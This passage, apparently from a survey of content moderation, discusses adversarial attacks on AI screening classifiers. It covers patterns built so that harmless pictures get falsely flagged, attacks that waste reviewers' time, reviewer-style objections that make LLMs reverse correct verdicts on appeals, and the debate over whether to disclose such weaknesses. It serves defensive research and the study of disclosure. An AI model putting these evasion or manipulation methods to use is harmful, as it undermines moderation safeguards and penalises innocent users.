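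Moderation that avoids false alarms can miss many harmful posts. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) compared Bluesky's labels with human judgements on a random set of posts. Every post that Bluesky had labelled was harmful, but it had labelled only six of the 27 harmful posts. Its moderators mostly review posts that users report or software selects, so they may never see a harmful post that is neither reported nor selected.

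### When attackers want a post to be flagged

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* describes patterns designed to cause false alarms. Shi and colleagues used them to attack four open models that screen the pictures and text people send to AI services. An attacker could share harmless-looking photos containing these patterns online and wait for other people to use them. The screening model would then block those people's requests, and the service might penalise their accounts.

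The method is roughly the reverse of the one Zhang and colleagues used against nudity detectors. It changes a harmless picture until the model's numerical summary of it resembles the summaries of many forbidden pictures. The attack succeeded 38% of the time with one forbidden picture and 85% of the time with 100. A larger set brings out the features the model associates with forbidden content in general, rather than details of one picture, such as a particular texture.

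In the main tests, the four models wrongly flagged between 76% and 86% of harmless requests with altered pictures. The attacker could also choose which kind of violation the screening model reported. When the researchers based the pattern on only violent or only sexual pictures, the model gave the chosen label 77% to 81% of the time. They describe the changes as imperceptible, but they judged this by inspection and with a numerical measure, without asking viewers.

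The attack requires the target model's weights. Pictures made for one screening model misled the others less than 4% of the time, so a platform that keeps its model secret has some protection. That protection may not last, because the researchers didn't try to make the patterns transfer to other models. They considered low transfer an advantage for a company that wants to disrupt a competitor without affecting its own service. Zhang and colleagues did try to make their attack transfer, and they succeeded against commercial systems.

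Lowering the threshold to catch more evasions also makes it easier for an attacker to get a harmless photo flagged. In the toy weapons classifier, changing every pixel by one step of brightness can raise the total by 2. A harmless photo with a total of −3.5 has a score of 0.03. The attacker has to change each pixel by two steps to get it flagged at a threshold of 0.5, but only by one step at a threshold of 0.15.

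A second model doesn't remove the conflict. If the platform removes a post when either model flags it, an evader has to mislead both models, but someone trying to get a harmless post removed has to mislead only one. If the platform requires both models to agree, the evader has to mislead only one. Sending disagreements to reviewers avoids both problems, but attackers can then use up reviewers' time.

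*RedHerring Attack* (2025) describes an attack that wastes reviewers' time. The attacker alters text so that an attack detector raises an alarm even though the classifier still judges the text correctly. Reviewers then check the verdict and find nothing wrong. If this happens often enough, they may stop trusting the detector and the company may abandon it, which would help people who are actually trying to evade moderation.

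Attackers can also exploit appeals and user reports if a language model reads them. *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (2026) shows that objections written in the style of a human reviewer can make such models reverse a correct verdict, for example by presenting a hateful post as a joke or a harmless one as coded hostility. A platform can limit the harm by having a person confirm serious penalties and by treating a flag as a reason to look at a post, not as proof that its author broke a rule.

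### Does publishing a weakness help evaders or defenders?

Researchers who find a weakness have to decide whom to tell and how much to publish. Several also limited where they ran their attacks. Conti and colleagues kept their offensive captchas off live social networks, and *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024), an earlier study of attacks that get legitimate requests blocked, ran its experiments on local computers with public data.

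They were less cautious about publishing their methods. Wang and colleagues released the code and data for *MTTM*, and Shi and colleagues released the code for their attack. The *MTTM* release gave developers a ready-made test but taught evaders little, because its alterations came from messages that people had already posted. The code from Shi and colleagues is more useful to evaders because it automates an attack that is much harder to carry out by hand.

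Companies respond unevenly to private reports of weaknesses. One large platform paid Shen and colleagues a reward for reporting the HDR attack, while three companies that Xia and Chen had told about the transparency problem still hadn't fixed it in their moderation services by the 2026 test. A private report gives a company time to fix a weakness but doesn't force it to, and customers who don't know about the weakness can't protect themselves in the meantime.

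The case for publishing weaknesses is strongest for those in the pipeline. Once a weakness is public, every site that uses the same software can check for it and may only need to change its settings to fix it. Secrecy offers little protection, since attackers can often infer a site's settings. A weakness in a classifier may have no complete fix, so published attack code can stay useful to evaders for years.

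Withholding a model's weights is easier to justify than withholding the fact that it has a weakness. Shi and colleagues' attack would have mostly failed without the weights, and the attack on Gmail's file detector also relied on a published model.

But a secret defence, like the one that now protects Gmail's file detector, is harder to test. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) points out that testers often calculate an attack on the original model and then try it on the defended one. The defended model can pass simply because its weaknesses are elsewhere. An attacker may still find those weaknesses, so outside testers need enough access to attack the defended model itself. A company can give them that access under an agreement without publishing the weights.
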